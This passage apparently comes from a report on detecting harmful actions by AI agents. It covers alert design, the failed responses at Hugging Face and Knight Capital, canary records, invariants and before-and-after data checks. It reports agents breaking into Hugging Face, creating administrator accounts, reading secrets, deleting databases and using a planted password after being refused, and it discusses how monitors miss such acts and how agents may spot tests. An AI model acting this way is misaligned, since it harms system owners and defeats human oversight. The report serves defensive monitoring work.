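| Alibaba: agent mining cryptocurrency | Firewall alert | Cause |
| OpenAI: message board, May | Staff watching an agent | Neither |
| OpenAI: administrator accounts, 26 June | Port sweep alert, 27 June | Cause |
| OpenAI: activity in its research network, July | Alert on unusual account activity, 19 July | Cause |
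| Hugging Face: break-in | Combined security signals | Cause |
| UK AI Security Institute: code proposal and fake accounts | Alert on outgoing data | Cause |
| PyPI: malicious package | Automatic security check | Cause |
| Google Music: deleted songs | User's complaint | Symptom, without an alert |
| Replit and PocketOS: deleted databases | Missing data | Symptom, without a known alert |
| DseWiki: posted messages | Moderator's observation | Symptom, without an alert |
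| Anthropic: four incidents | Transcript review | Neither |

In all six cases where an automatic alert or check came first, it was based on a cause. This doesn't clearly favor alerts on causes, because in several of the cases there was hardly a symptom to detect. Hugging Face, for example, found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later summary, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the hacking tests. Customers had normal service throughout, so an alert on service quality might never have fired while the agents were there.

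OpenAI's store in June and July is the only case in the table where both types of alert are known to have fired. The cause-based alert, triggered by a port sweep, came eight days before the symptom-based one, but only the later alert led responders to the administrator accounts. The port sweep could have been innocent, but the store had stopped working and needed repair whatever the cause.

Most of these cause-based alerts also fired on something other than the agent's most important write. The alert at OpenAI fired on network scanning, and the one at the UK institute fired on data sent through Tor. Only PyPI's check clearly examined the written item. Agents that spend days exploring other people's systems produce many such signals, as human intruders do, but the shop's agent did nothing that a firewall would report. The public evidence therefore supports cause-based alerts for agents that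 stray into systems where they don't belong. It contains no alert of either type for agents that make quiet mistakes in records they are supposed to edit, so we can conclude little about those cases.

### Causes for irreversible writes, symptoms for the rest?

One possible compromise is to use cause-based alerts for actions that nobody can undo and symptom-based alerts for everything else. This follows from Ewaschuk's exception for symptoms that come too late. If an agent files a document in the wrong folder, waiting until someone asks for it does little harm. If it deletes data that has no backup, or emails one customer's details to another, finding out later will not reverse the damage. False alarms are also easier to justify when one correct alert might save something irreplaceable.

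An alert doesn't stop the write that triggers it. PocketOS's agent reportedly finished its deletions in nine seconds, so even an engineer who was alerted immediately could have done nothing about them. Writes like these have to be checked before they happen. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Alerts are still useful when irreversible writes come in a series, because an early alert can prevent the later writes.

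Many writes are also reversible only for a while. The shop's last good backup, for example, expired about twelve and a half hours before the clerk recognised the problem. Relying on symptoms is safe only if

$$T_{\text{symptom}} < R$$

where $T_{\text{symptom}}$ is the time until a symptom leads someone to recognise the problem, and $R$ is how long the organisation can still restore the old value. Keeping backups for two weeks instead of three days would have met this condition at the shop without any new alert, though it would not have brought back the misdirected parcel. For slower symptoms, such as a wrong date of birth in a pension file, no ordinary backup schedule is long enough.

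It can also be hard to tell in advance which writes are irreversible. A post like the one on Meta's internal forum is easy to delete, but deleting it doesn't make employees forget the data that its bad advice exposed to them. A company could treat every write as irreversible by default, but then it would get the flood of alerts that the compromise was supposed to avoid.

Some Google engineers think the choice between symptoms and causes is a distraction. Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, propose building alerts in layers. The base layer alerts the team when a service is in danger of missing its objective. The next layer warns of approaching trouble, such as a disk that will be full in a week. The layer above that consists of alerts on unusual states, which can often wait for business hours. A team should add a layer only when the ones below it work well.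 If the base alerts missed more than one or two of the team's last ten incidents, it should improve them before adding another layer.

This is good advice for the shop, which would probably gain more from measuring whether parcels reach customers than from an alert on every odd database write. It works less well for agents that can reach outside systems. No measure of a company's own service will cover a stranger's wiki, so a company that waited for a complete base of such measures would never add the cause-based alerts that came first in most of the cases above.

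One of Ewaschuk's two suggestions for using causes without paging anyone about them is to add a short list of the cause-based rules currently firing to every symptom-based page. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders could have learned about the port sweep from such a list in the same page that reported the store was down. They could also have learned about the two new administrator accounts, if a rule for those had existed. They would have had less to work out, but the page would not have come any sooner.

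Ewaschuk also suggests putting less urgent alerts into a daily report. An operator could list each day's new accounts, deletions and writes outside a task's scope. These changes would appear in the report within 24 hours, whereas Anthropic's oldest incidents went unnoticed for months. Ewaschuk insists that a named person review the report every day, because in his experience alerts sent only to a mailing list are soon ignored.

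## Why do alerts that fire still fail to start a response?

In several of the incidents so far, much of the delay came after the first signal. An alert leads to a response only if somebody reads it, judges it serious, and has the authority to stop whatever is causing it. The response can fail at any of these steps even when the monitoring works as designed.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

During their intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took about two thirds of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. They began the break-in with an upload at 04:35 UTC on Saturday. By 22:43 that evening, they had used a single stolen credential to gain administrator control over several groups of servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team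 had cut off network access.

Hugging Face's staff therefore recognised the break-in within 58 hours of the first upload, about half the five-day limit that the date of the public announcement implies. They might have recognised it sooner if the company's software had paged them. Hugging Face credits its automated triage with connecting the separate signals that revealed the attack, but the software then failed to raise the alert's severity and page the staff on call, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a security company's summary of the detailed report that Hugging Face published on 27 July. In noze's account, nothing connected the signals while the attack was running, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's statement.

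Hatagale reports that this slowed the response but doesn't give the length of the delay. If the alert concerned activity inside Hugging Face's systems, the delay could have been anything from minutes to most of the 58 hours. The company now promises to page someone within minutes after a severe signal on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

Hugging Face also had several days of warnings from blocked attempts to misuse its servers, but nobody followed them up, according to *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* by the security firm Kaspersky. Security software often files a blocked attempt as routine information. That is sensible for a single attempt, because the defence worked, but hundreds suggest an attacker who will keep trying until something gets through. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of these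 alerts when their number jumps.

At Hugging Face, by contrast, no alert fired when the agents used one key to register 181 devices on the company's private network, according to Kaspersky.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its own systems had been reporting since before the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, described the events in an order settling its case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

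According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges when a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. This left an old, defective function called Power Peg on that server, and nobody checked the installation. When customers' orders reached the server, it kept buying or selling shares without registering that it had already filled the orders.

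From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent emails that named the order program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

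When trading began, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. Senior staff noticed almost at once that positions were building up. But the monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display Knight's limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The positions were also accumulating in an account that held trades from other sources, which made their origin hard to identify.

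Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its engineers tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more.

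The SEC found that adding the emails to Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That seems likely, since Knight had almost an hour and a half to react, but the right person would have had to understand the messages as well as receive them. An engineer who did not know that Power Peg still existed might have read "Power Peg disabled" as confirmation that an old function was safely switched off.

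### Four million alerts at Huawei

Knight's staff ignored messages that nobody had meant as alerts. Engineers also miss real alerts when the alerts are badly written or too numerous. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) analysed more than four million alerts that 2,010 rules produced at Huawei Cloud over two years. They looked for faulty patterns in the rules whose alerts took longest to handle and in the hours with the most alerts, and experienced engineers confirmed six. They then asked 18 on-call engineers how much each pattern hindered diagnosis.

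| Faulty pattern | What it looks like | Engineers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name | "Instance x is abnormal" | All 18 see an effect, 11 a high one |
| Misleading severity | A minor fault ranked as urgent, or the reverse | 16 see an effect |
| Unsuitable or outdated rule | An alert on a busy processor that affects no customer | 13 see a high effect |
| Brief or flickering alerts | The alert clears itself, then returns | 17 see an effect |
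| Repeating alerts | One rule fires for hours | 17 see an effect |
| Cascading alerts | One fault sets off alerts in every service that depends on it | All 18 see an effect |

During one morning's flood of alerts, engineers received 2,751 in five hours, or about 550 an hour. Yang and colleagues estimate that a team can handle at most 200 an hour. A single rule with the lowest severity level produced about 30% of the alerts. Such floods happened every week or even every day, and 17 of the 18 engineers called them exhausting.

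The engineers cope by blocking alerts that seem to carry no information, merging duplicates, tracing related alerts back to a common source, and using a statistical model to pick out unfamiliar alerts that may precede a larger failure. They consider all four methods effective, but most of the rules need manual updates when the services change. Only four of the 18 engineers found the written instructions for handling each alert helpful, and none of those four had more than three years' experience.

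Blocking alerts is the riskiest of these habits for anyone watching agents. Suppose the invented shop's engineers had blocked an alert for bulk changes to customer records because routine clean-ups kept triggering it. They would have received no alert when the agent overwrote 340 addresses. The survey can't show how often this happens, because it measures the opinions of a few engineers at one company, not the faults they missed.

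### One real alert in 212

Even a clear, well-written alert will usually be false if the event it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that one agent run in 20,000 contains a harmful write, and that a detector catches 95% of these runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would be respectable. In 20,000 runs, it raises on average 0.95 real alerts and about 200 false ones. The probability that a given alert is real is

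$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 19{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{212}$$

More than 99% of the alerts are false, compared with 11% of the incidents that monitors raised in Microsoft's generative AI services. If a company runs 10,000 agents a day and each alert takes five minutes to check, someone spends more than eight hours a day checking alerts and finds a real one about once every two days. After a week, that person will have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

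Catching more of the harmful runs barely helps, whereas raising fewer false alarms helps a great deal:

| Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 212 |
| 100% | 1% | 201 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 22 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 3 |

Ewaschuk holds that a page should be right at least half the time, which would allow only one false alarm in about 21,000 harmless runs. Few detectors that have to interpret an agent's behaviour are likely to meet that limit.

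A second check on the flagged runs is a cheaper way to improve the odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by the ratio between its rate of catching harmful runs and its rate of flagging harmless ones. The first detector's ratio is 95% to 1%, or 95. If a second check catches 90% of the harmful runs that reach it and wrongly passes on 5% of the harmless ones, its ratio is 18, and the combined odds are

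$$\frac{1}{19{,}999} \times 95 \times 18 \approx 0.086$$

About one alert in 13 is now real. The price is that the two checks together miss 14.5% of harmful runs, up from 5%.

This is the argument for triage like Hugging Face's. The multiplication is valid only if the two checks' errors are independent. Two language models that read the same transcript may both accept the same misleading explanation, so checking a firewall record would probably help more than having a second model read the transcript.

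### Severity and ownership

An alert's *severity* determines whether it wakes somebody, waits for the next working day or only goes into a log. Engineers normally assign it to a rule before any incident has happened. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the right severity depends heavily on knowing the particular system, and that the right severity changes as the system does.

Agents make this harder because the same event can be trivial in one place and serious in another. For example, it is normal for an agent to save a note in its own sandbox, but if it saves the note where agents on unrelated tasks can read it, it has broken the separation the sandbox was meant to provide.

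OpenAI's plan after the July break-in ranks behaviour partly by which boundary an agent crosses. OpenAI says the new triggers for escalation will include attempts to get around a restriction, unauthorised coordination between separate runs, and bypassing another organisation's security. The messages that a team saw in May would have required escalation under this plan.

Someone also has to be responsible for responding to the alert. OpenAI says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and several specialist teams may be needed to interpret it. A network engineer who sees odd traffic and a researcher who sees odd messages can each reasonably assume that another team is dealing with the rest of the problem. OpenAI therefore plans to specify which teams must join a response, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or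 approve a restart.

Assigning an alert to someone does not help much if that person lacks clear authority or instructions. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, an engineer who wanted to stop the order program would have had to weigh halting around 1% of all trading in US-listed shares against a fault that nobody yet understood.

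### When a test seems to explain the alert

Responders often close an alert once they find an innocent cause. A hacking test explains only attacks on its own targets, but it can seem to explain almost any suspicious behaviour, as it may have done for OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June. Responders who trace an alert to a test still need to check whether the system under attack is one of its targets.

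False alarms can also be a smaller share of alerts in such tests, because harmful runs can be much more common. In the exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. The detector from the earlier example would have flagged 9.5 of those ten runs on average and about one of the other 112, so roughly nine in ten alerts would have been real.

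That is optimistic, because permitted attacks would cause many more false alarms than ordinary office work. But even if the detector had flagged 8% of the clean runs, slightly more than half of its alerts would have been real. An alert during a hacking test with internet access therefore deserves more attention than the same alert elsewhere, though responders may be inclined to give it less.

### Stopping when nobody answers

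A company can have software stop the activity without relying on people who may be asleep, overloaded or unsure. In its August 2026 report, OpenAI said it was building a system to end a test if paged staff do not respond within a short time. It was also developing a way to halt all runs of a particular test or type of agent at once. Its alerts now draw on programs that read models' reasoning, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

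An automatic stop changes the cost of a false alarm. Paging an engineer 211 times for nothing will ruin the engineer's attention, but stopping 211 harmless test runs only wastes some computing time. If $c$ is the cost of interrupting a harmless run and $H$ is the further harm that stopping a bad one prevents, an automatic stop is worthwhile when

$$H > \frac{1-p}{p}\,c$$

where $p$ is the probability that an alert is real. With $p = 1/212$, $H$ has to be more than 211 times $c$. A break-in at another company easily meets that condition, whereas a misfiled document probably doesn't. The cost $c$ is also higher outside testing, since an agent that stops halfway through updating a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

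An automatic stop could have prevented much of Knight's loss. The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight took on about $6.65 billion in positions over 45 minutes. If the pace was steady, that was about $2.5 million a second, so a stop at the limit would have triggered within about a second, and even one set at $1 billion would have triggered in under seven minutes. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the program that failed.

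The evidence for the newer remedies is weaker. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it expanded that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If the page had come a little over a day before the breach, it would have arrived on 10 July, when the agents had already been on the internet for two days. Staff would still have had to respond by stopping the test.

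Hugging Face has published no test of its faster paging either. Kaspersky recommends drills that measure how quickly key staff respond at night and on weekends. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded attack against an organisation's defences and noting which of the 17,600 actions first triggers an alert, and whether ordinary work triggers the same alert. Only 56 of those actions took data out of Hugging Face, so an alert triggered only by data theft would have had few chances to fire. An organisation could combine the replay with a drill by running it unannounced on a Saturday night and timing how long someone takes to stop the agent.

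## Can canaries and checks on the data reveal a bad write before users do?

The invented shop's agent overwrote 340 addresses without setting off an alert. To find that mistake early, someone would have had to check the data or test the agent on a task whose right outcome they already knew. Engineers have methods for both, and three of them share the name *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them first.

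| | What engineers do | What they compare | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Give a new version to a small share of users | The new version's results with the old version's | A version that does worse |
| Canary probe | Send a test request at regular intervals | The outcome with the known right one | A lasting fault that the test triggers |
| Canary record | Plant a record that no legitimate task should touch | The record with its original contents | A write that reaches the record |

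### Canary releases

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers install a change on a small part of a service, the canary, and leave the rest, the control, as it was. They compare the two for a limited time, then extend the change to everyone or withdraw it. In the chapter's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but if it receives only 5% of traffic, just 1% of all requests fail. Engineers could easily mistake that for ordinary errors, so they have to count errors separately for each version.

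Google and Netflix built a free tool, Kayenta, to automate the comparison. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes how engineers send a small share of traffic, such as 1%, to the new version and to freshly started copies of the old one. They use fresh copies because a program that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks. Kayenta runs a statistical test on each metric and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it continues the release, asks a person to decide, or withdraws the new version. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

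With agents, the new version might be a different model, prompt or set of tools. A company could give it 5% of the tasks and compare the results. This works well if the new version is much worse, but it can take a long time to reveal a slight decline. In the earlier example of a company that gets 400 complaints a day, a fault that added 20 a day stood out after nine days. If only 5% of users have the faulty version, they normally send 20 complaints a day, and the fault adds one. After $d$ days, the excess in units of the usual variation is

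$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{20d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{20}}$$

This takes 180 days to reach 3, so the company would need that long to be confident that the fault existed, although the canary release would spare 95% of users from it. However, a wave of complaints unrelated to the new version should affect both groups, so comparing them is less likely to mislead than a simple daily count.

Google warns that the canary and the control often share data stores, so a bad canary can harm the control too. If the new version of an agent corrupts customer records in a shared database, agents on the old version will read and act on those records. Withdrawing the new version stops further bad writes but doesn't undo the existing ones.

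The release also has to last long enough for the damage to show. Google recommends running it for at least as long as the system takes to process one unit of work. For the shop, that would mean waiting days, until parcels had arrived or come back. The shop could decide much sooner if it checked the addresses directly and included the number of unexplained changes in its metrics.

### Canary probes

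If engineers send a probe every $T$ minutes and a fault begins at a random moment between two probes, they wait $T/2$ minutes on average for the next one, and never more than $T$. An hourly probe therefore adds 30 minutes on average, plus the time the test takes to run. This assumes that the fault lasts and that the probe triggers it every time. If each probe triggers it only with probability $q$, the average wait is

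$$T\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For a fault that appears in one run in a thousand, an hourly probe takes about 42 days on average.

A test of an ordinary web service usually compares its reply with a known right answer, but a test of an agent has to check the final state of everything the agent could have changed. To test the postcode task, the shop could prepare a table of invented customers, give the agent the same instruction, and compare the whole table with a correct version made in advance. Checking only the postcodes would have missed the overwritten addresses. The test would also have missed them if each invented customer's billing and delivery addresses matched, since copying one over the other would have changed nothing.

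Agents also behave differently when they repeat a task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single probe with this task would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 probes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Khurdi found no task on which a model did damage in every run.

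Repeating a fixed test has worked poorly in ordinary software too. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, reproduced 20 real faults in four widely used data systems, none of which had raised an error. They first ran a sample of the systems' existing tests continually against the live system, in effect as canary probes. These detected one of the 20 faults, because a test that always creates the same file doesn't reveal a fault that affects other files. They then used software to turn the tests into general checks that run on whatever real users are doing. These detected 15 of the faults, in a median of about 0.2 seconds.

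The faults were program bugs, and the sample is small, but the same reasoning applies to agents. A company that tests an agent every hour by having it format postcodes would learn little about how it issues refunds or merges accounts. It would learn more by checking the agent's real runs, if it can do so without knowing the right answer in advance.

Probes on live systems can also do harm. Google points out that artificial requests to a billing system could charge customers' cards. Probing a separate copy of the system is safer, but it won't reproduce a fault that depends on the live system's settings or data.

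An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, for example because every customer in the table has an address at "example.com", and behave more carefully than usual. The probe would then pass while real tasks went wrong. Agents can also miss a test or mistake real work for one. Opus 4.7, for example, took a real company for the fictional target of an exercise. Engineers can make probes harder to spot by building them from old tasks with the names changed and mixing them with ordinary work, but they can't easily confirm that the agent took a probe for real work.

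### Canary records

A canary record needs no test run, because it sits among the real data. Suppose that a table has a million rows, of which 100 are planted, and that an agent mistakenly changes $n$ rows chosen at random. The probability that it changes at least one planted row is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^n$$

| Rows changed by mistake | Chance of hitting a planted row |
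|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 340 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The shop would need to plant about 8,800 fake customer records, nearly 1% of the table, to have a 95% chance of catching a mistake that affects 340 random rows.

But agents rarely choose rows at random. An agent usually writes a condition, such as "every customer whose billing address differs from the delivery address", and the database changes every row that meets it. The mistake is caught only if a planted row meets the condition, so a mistake that affects half the table can still go unnoticed. The chance of catching a particular mistake is therefore often close to either 0 or 100%, not the value the formula gives. One planted customer with two different addresses would have been enough to catch a mistake that affected all such customers, but it is hard to guess which groups of records a future mistake will affect.

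*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports an experiment that used canary records with small open models and nine database products. The researchers marked every 50th row of an invented shop's production data as a canary. In 612 of 7,344 runs, the agent destroyed or altered a canary when the task did not call for it. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a broader measure that also counted other lost or changed production data. Under this measure, 698 runs had damage, so the canaries revealed about 88% of the runs with known damage.

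A real company would probably catch a smaller share of bad writes, because one row in 50 is 200 times as dense as the 100 per million above. Many of the agents also emptied or deleted whole tables, which destroys every canary in them. The canaries did less well when the damage was selective. In one task, the agent had to fix a nightly revenue report that kept failing because five orders had negative totals. In 19 runs, about 3% of the runs of this task, it deleted production orders without touching a canary. Deleting five orders at random would have had a 10% chance of hitting a canary, but the agent presumably picked the orders that broke the report, and it had no chance of hitting a canary if none of those orders was one.

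Some legitimate tasks also have to change planted records. The shop asked its agent to reformat every customer's postcode, so an alert on any change to a planted customer would have fired even if the agent had made no mistakes. Kaya and colleagues dealt with this by specifying which changes to canaries each task justified, such as a 10% price increase on orders from Turkish customers. The shop could set its alert to fire only when a planted customer's street changed. It would also have to keep planted customers out of its mailings and sales figures.

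A planted password avoids most of these problems, because no task should use it. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's login details in an application table and gave the agents accounts with limited permissions. In 106 of 4,032 runs, the agent came across the password, and in 24 of those it used the password to log in, almost always after the database had refused one of its requests. The password worked in the experiment, but a company could plant one that opens nothing and alert its security team whenever anyone tries it. Such alerts should rarely be false, and one might have exposed the agents that read 956 secrets in OpenAI's research network, if those agents had tried a planted password.

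### Rules that the data should always obey

An *invariant* is a statement about data that should always be true, such as "debits equal credits" or "every order belongs to an existing customer." A program can check invariants on real data without knowing the right value of any particular record.

Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied how often software breaks such rules without raising an error. They sampled failures that users had reported in nine widely used systems that spread data or work over many machines. On average, 39% of these failures were silent, meaning that the system appeared to be working but did not behave as promised. For example, the coordination service ZooKeeper keeps a temporary entry for each connected program and should delete it when the program disconnects. In one case, a program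 crashed but its entry remained, and other programs kept trying to connect to it.

Lou and colleagues studied 109 of these failures. In 34, the users explained how they had noticed, and it was always through an indirect sign. About a third saw an error in a different request, and the rest saw something odd in a log, a file or the speed of another task. One group found deletion markers in a table they had never deleted anything from. They noticed in time to cancel a data migration and said they had been "quite lucky". As with the incidents in earlier sections, the sample leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

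In 73% of the failures, a test run before release covered the guarantee that the system later violated, but not under the conditions that caused the violation. In 40%, the system met the guarantee at first and violated it later. This is a reason to keep checking old data as well as new entries, because the shop's addresses were right until the agent changed them.

The database MongoDB has left many of its internal checks switched on in live use since 2014, and it had the lowest share of silent failures of the nine systems, at 20%. The checks may explain this by turning silent failures into visible ones, but the systems also differ in many other ways.

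The main obstacle is writing the rules. Slack's *data consistency checks* notes that developers have very little software for verifying data once an application has written it. Lou and colleagues built a tool that infers rules from the tests developers add after past bugs. In their own evaluation, it caught six of seven later failures. In the 2025 study, the same method caught only five of 20 faults, so the first result was probably too favourable.

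Even accurate rules can produce many false alarms. The 2025 checkers were wrong in 0.6% to 3.2% of their checks, depending on the system. On ZooKeeper, a rate of 1.3% produced 403 false alarms in half an hour. Engineers could switch off the two rules that caused nearly all of them, but someone would first have to identify those rules.

Simple invariants can already catch some agents' mistakes. Google's Gemini agent moved a user's files into a folder that did not exist, then checked its work only by listing the old folder. According to Vanlightly, it found no files there and declared that stage complete. Moving files should leave their total number unchanged, so the agent or its harness could have found them missing straight away by counting the files in both places.

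### How Google layers its protection

Google's chapter on data integrity describes three layers of protection. They are *soft deletion*, which keeps a deleted item recoverable for a while before the system destroys it, backups with a tested way to restore them, and regular validation of the stored data. Google does not count live copies of a database as a layer, because synchronisation will also copy a mistaken deletion to all of them, probably before anyone can react.

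The third layer has to find problems before the soft-deleted items and backups expire, which can happen quickly in some databases. Kaya and colleagues found that ClickHouse, by default, lets users restore a dropped table for only eight minutes. A nightly check would be too late, but an immediate alert on a canary record might give users time to restore the table.

How fast the data disappears also affects which checks work. Google contrasts a bug that replaces a million rows with ten in a minute with one that deletes ten rows a minute for weeks. Almost any check on the table's size would catch the sudden loss. The slow bug deletes 14,400 rows a day. If the table starts with a million rows and an alert fires when it shrinks by more than 5% in a day, the alert still won't have fired after four weeks, when 40% of the rows are gone. Comparing the table's size with last month's, as well as yesterday's,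 would catch the slow loss.

### Reconciliation

None of the simple invariants would have caught the shop's wrong addresses, because each was a real address in the right format. Catching them required *reconciliation*, which means comparing two independent records of the same facts. The clerk did this by hand on Thursday when she compared a label with a customer's order email.

A program could have compared every customer's address with their latest order email each night at 02:00. It would have found the mistake on Tuesday, 16 hours and 48 minutes after the write instead of more than 77 hours after it. By then the shop would already have printed the first wrong label, but it would still have had its last good backup.

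Many mismatches are harmless, because people move house after placing an order. If 5,000 customers have an old address in their latest email, the 340 new mismatches would be hard to spot in the total. They would be easy to see if the program listed only mismatches that had appeared since the previous night and left out customers who had requested a change themselves.

The two records also have to be independent. If the shop had compared its database with its parcel labels, the two would have matched, because the warehouse prints the labels from the database. Another organisation, such as a bank or a supplier, often holds the independent record. In July, OpenAI's independent record was Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials.

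### Comparing the state before and after a run

The most direct check on an agent compares the data before and after it works. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe a version that has four steps:

1. Save a copy of every table before the run.
2. After the run, list all the rows that are new, missing or different.
3. Cross off the changes that the task required, and fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update.
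4. Treat anything left over as an unintended side effect.

This comparison can catch a wrong value even if nobody knows the right one, because it shows changes that the task does not account for. It would have listed 340 changed addresses next to the expected postcode changes right after the shop's agent finished on Monday, hours before the warehouse printed the first label. The comparison needs a list of what the task may change, as does an alert on writes outside the task's scope.

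*Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a slightly different method from this comparison, examining the agent's own list of writes. If an agent deletes a record and then restores it, the list contains two writes but the comparison shows no change. If a write causes another program to alter more records, the comparison shows those changes but the list does not.

In a benchmark, the agent usually has the data to itself, but in a live database, customers and other programs also make changes during the run, and these would show up as side effects of the agent's run. The operator can tell them apart from the agent's changes with a database log that records which session made each change. The operator can also let the agent work on a copy and transfer its changes only after checking them.

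Some databases make this easier through *transactions*, which group changes so the user can accept or cancel them together. But an operator has to know which changes a transaction can undo. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, cancelling the transaction restored a deleted table in PostgreSQL and SQLite, but not in MySQL and MariaDB, which had already made the deletion permanent.

### Benchmarks that look for collateral damage

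AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark set in simulated everyday apps, tested the final state for unexpected changes, or "collateral damage". Several benchmarks from 2026 extend this approach. All those in the table except *Task Success Is Not Enough* inspect the data itself.

| Benchmark | Design | What counts as damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pysklo and colleagues, February | 224 tasks in copies of four office services, nine models | Any change that the task does not explain | Models passed 29% to 76% of tasks |
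| Khurdi, August | 20 business tasks, nine models, repeated runs | An irreversible change outside the task's scope | Damage on 7 of 20 tasks for a small model, 1 of 20 for the most capable |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough*, October | 201 office tasks with traps, eleven models | A write that the user did not authorise | 5.5% to 25.9% of runs, depending on the model |
| Kaya and colleagues, November | 12 core tasks, nine databases, four small models | Lost or wrongly changed production data | 9.5% of runs |

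The rates cannot be compared with one another, and they do not apply to ordinary work because most of the tasks contain deliberate hazards. In the first row, a task may have failed only because it was unfinished, so the pass rates do not show how often side effects occurred.

The benchmarks are more useful for deciding what to check. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A company choosing between them by task success would have missed this difference.

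In the same benchmark, unauthorised writes were about twice as common when the target record was linked to others. The rate was 22.1% for tasks involving email threads, recurring meetings or similar structures, and 21.0% where related records were in different tools, compared with 9.4% for isolated records. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that an operator who can't compare every record should start with those linked to the one the agent was asked to change. For the same reason, a canary record linked to the target is probably more useful than one placed at random in the table.

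Comparing states can also reveal damage that the agent's messages don't mention. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business cases, such as product returns and insurance claims, and compares each final database with a prepared one, field by field. This reveals a duplicate support ticket, for example, even if the agent reports success.

### What a check on the data can miss

A check can miss a bad write if it reads the wrong data. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that applied the correct solution to the agent's database to score the result, and never restored the agent's version. If a separate program scored the run afterwards, it found that solution instead of the agent's work. In a test of this fault, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check. A company's check could fail in the same way if it ran after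 a nightly restore had replaced the agent's changes.

A larger gap is that comparing an operator's own databases doesn't reveal changes to outside systems. At OpenAI, it would not have revealed the agents' posts on a German wiki. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this problem by intercepting all of the agent's network traffic and sending it to copies of the outside services. In live use, an operator could record every outgoing request and compare the list with what the task allowed. The record would show that an agent had sent something to a wiki, but not necessarily what the wiki's software did with it.

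The hardest error to catch is a wrong value in a field the agent was allowed to change. Suppose a pension company asks an agent to correct a date of birth, and the agent types 1957 instead of 1975. The date is valid, no canary record has changed, and a before-and-after comparison shows a change only in the field the agent was supposed to edit. Reconciling the date with a birth certificate or tax record would catch the error. If the company has no such record, someone has to compare what the agent was asked to do with what it did.

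## How many agent runs must be audited to find a rare bad write?

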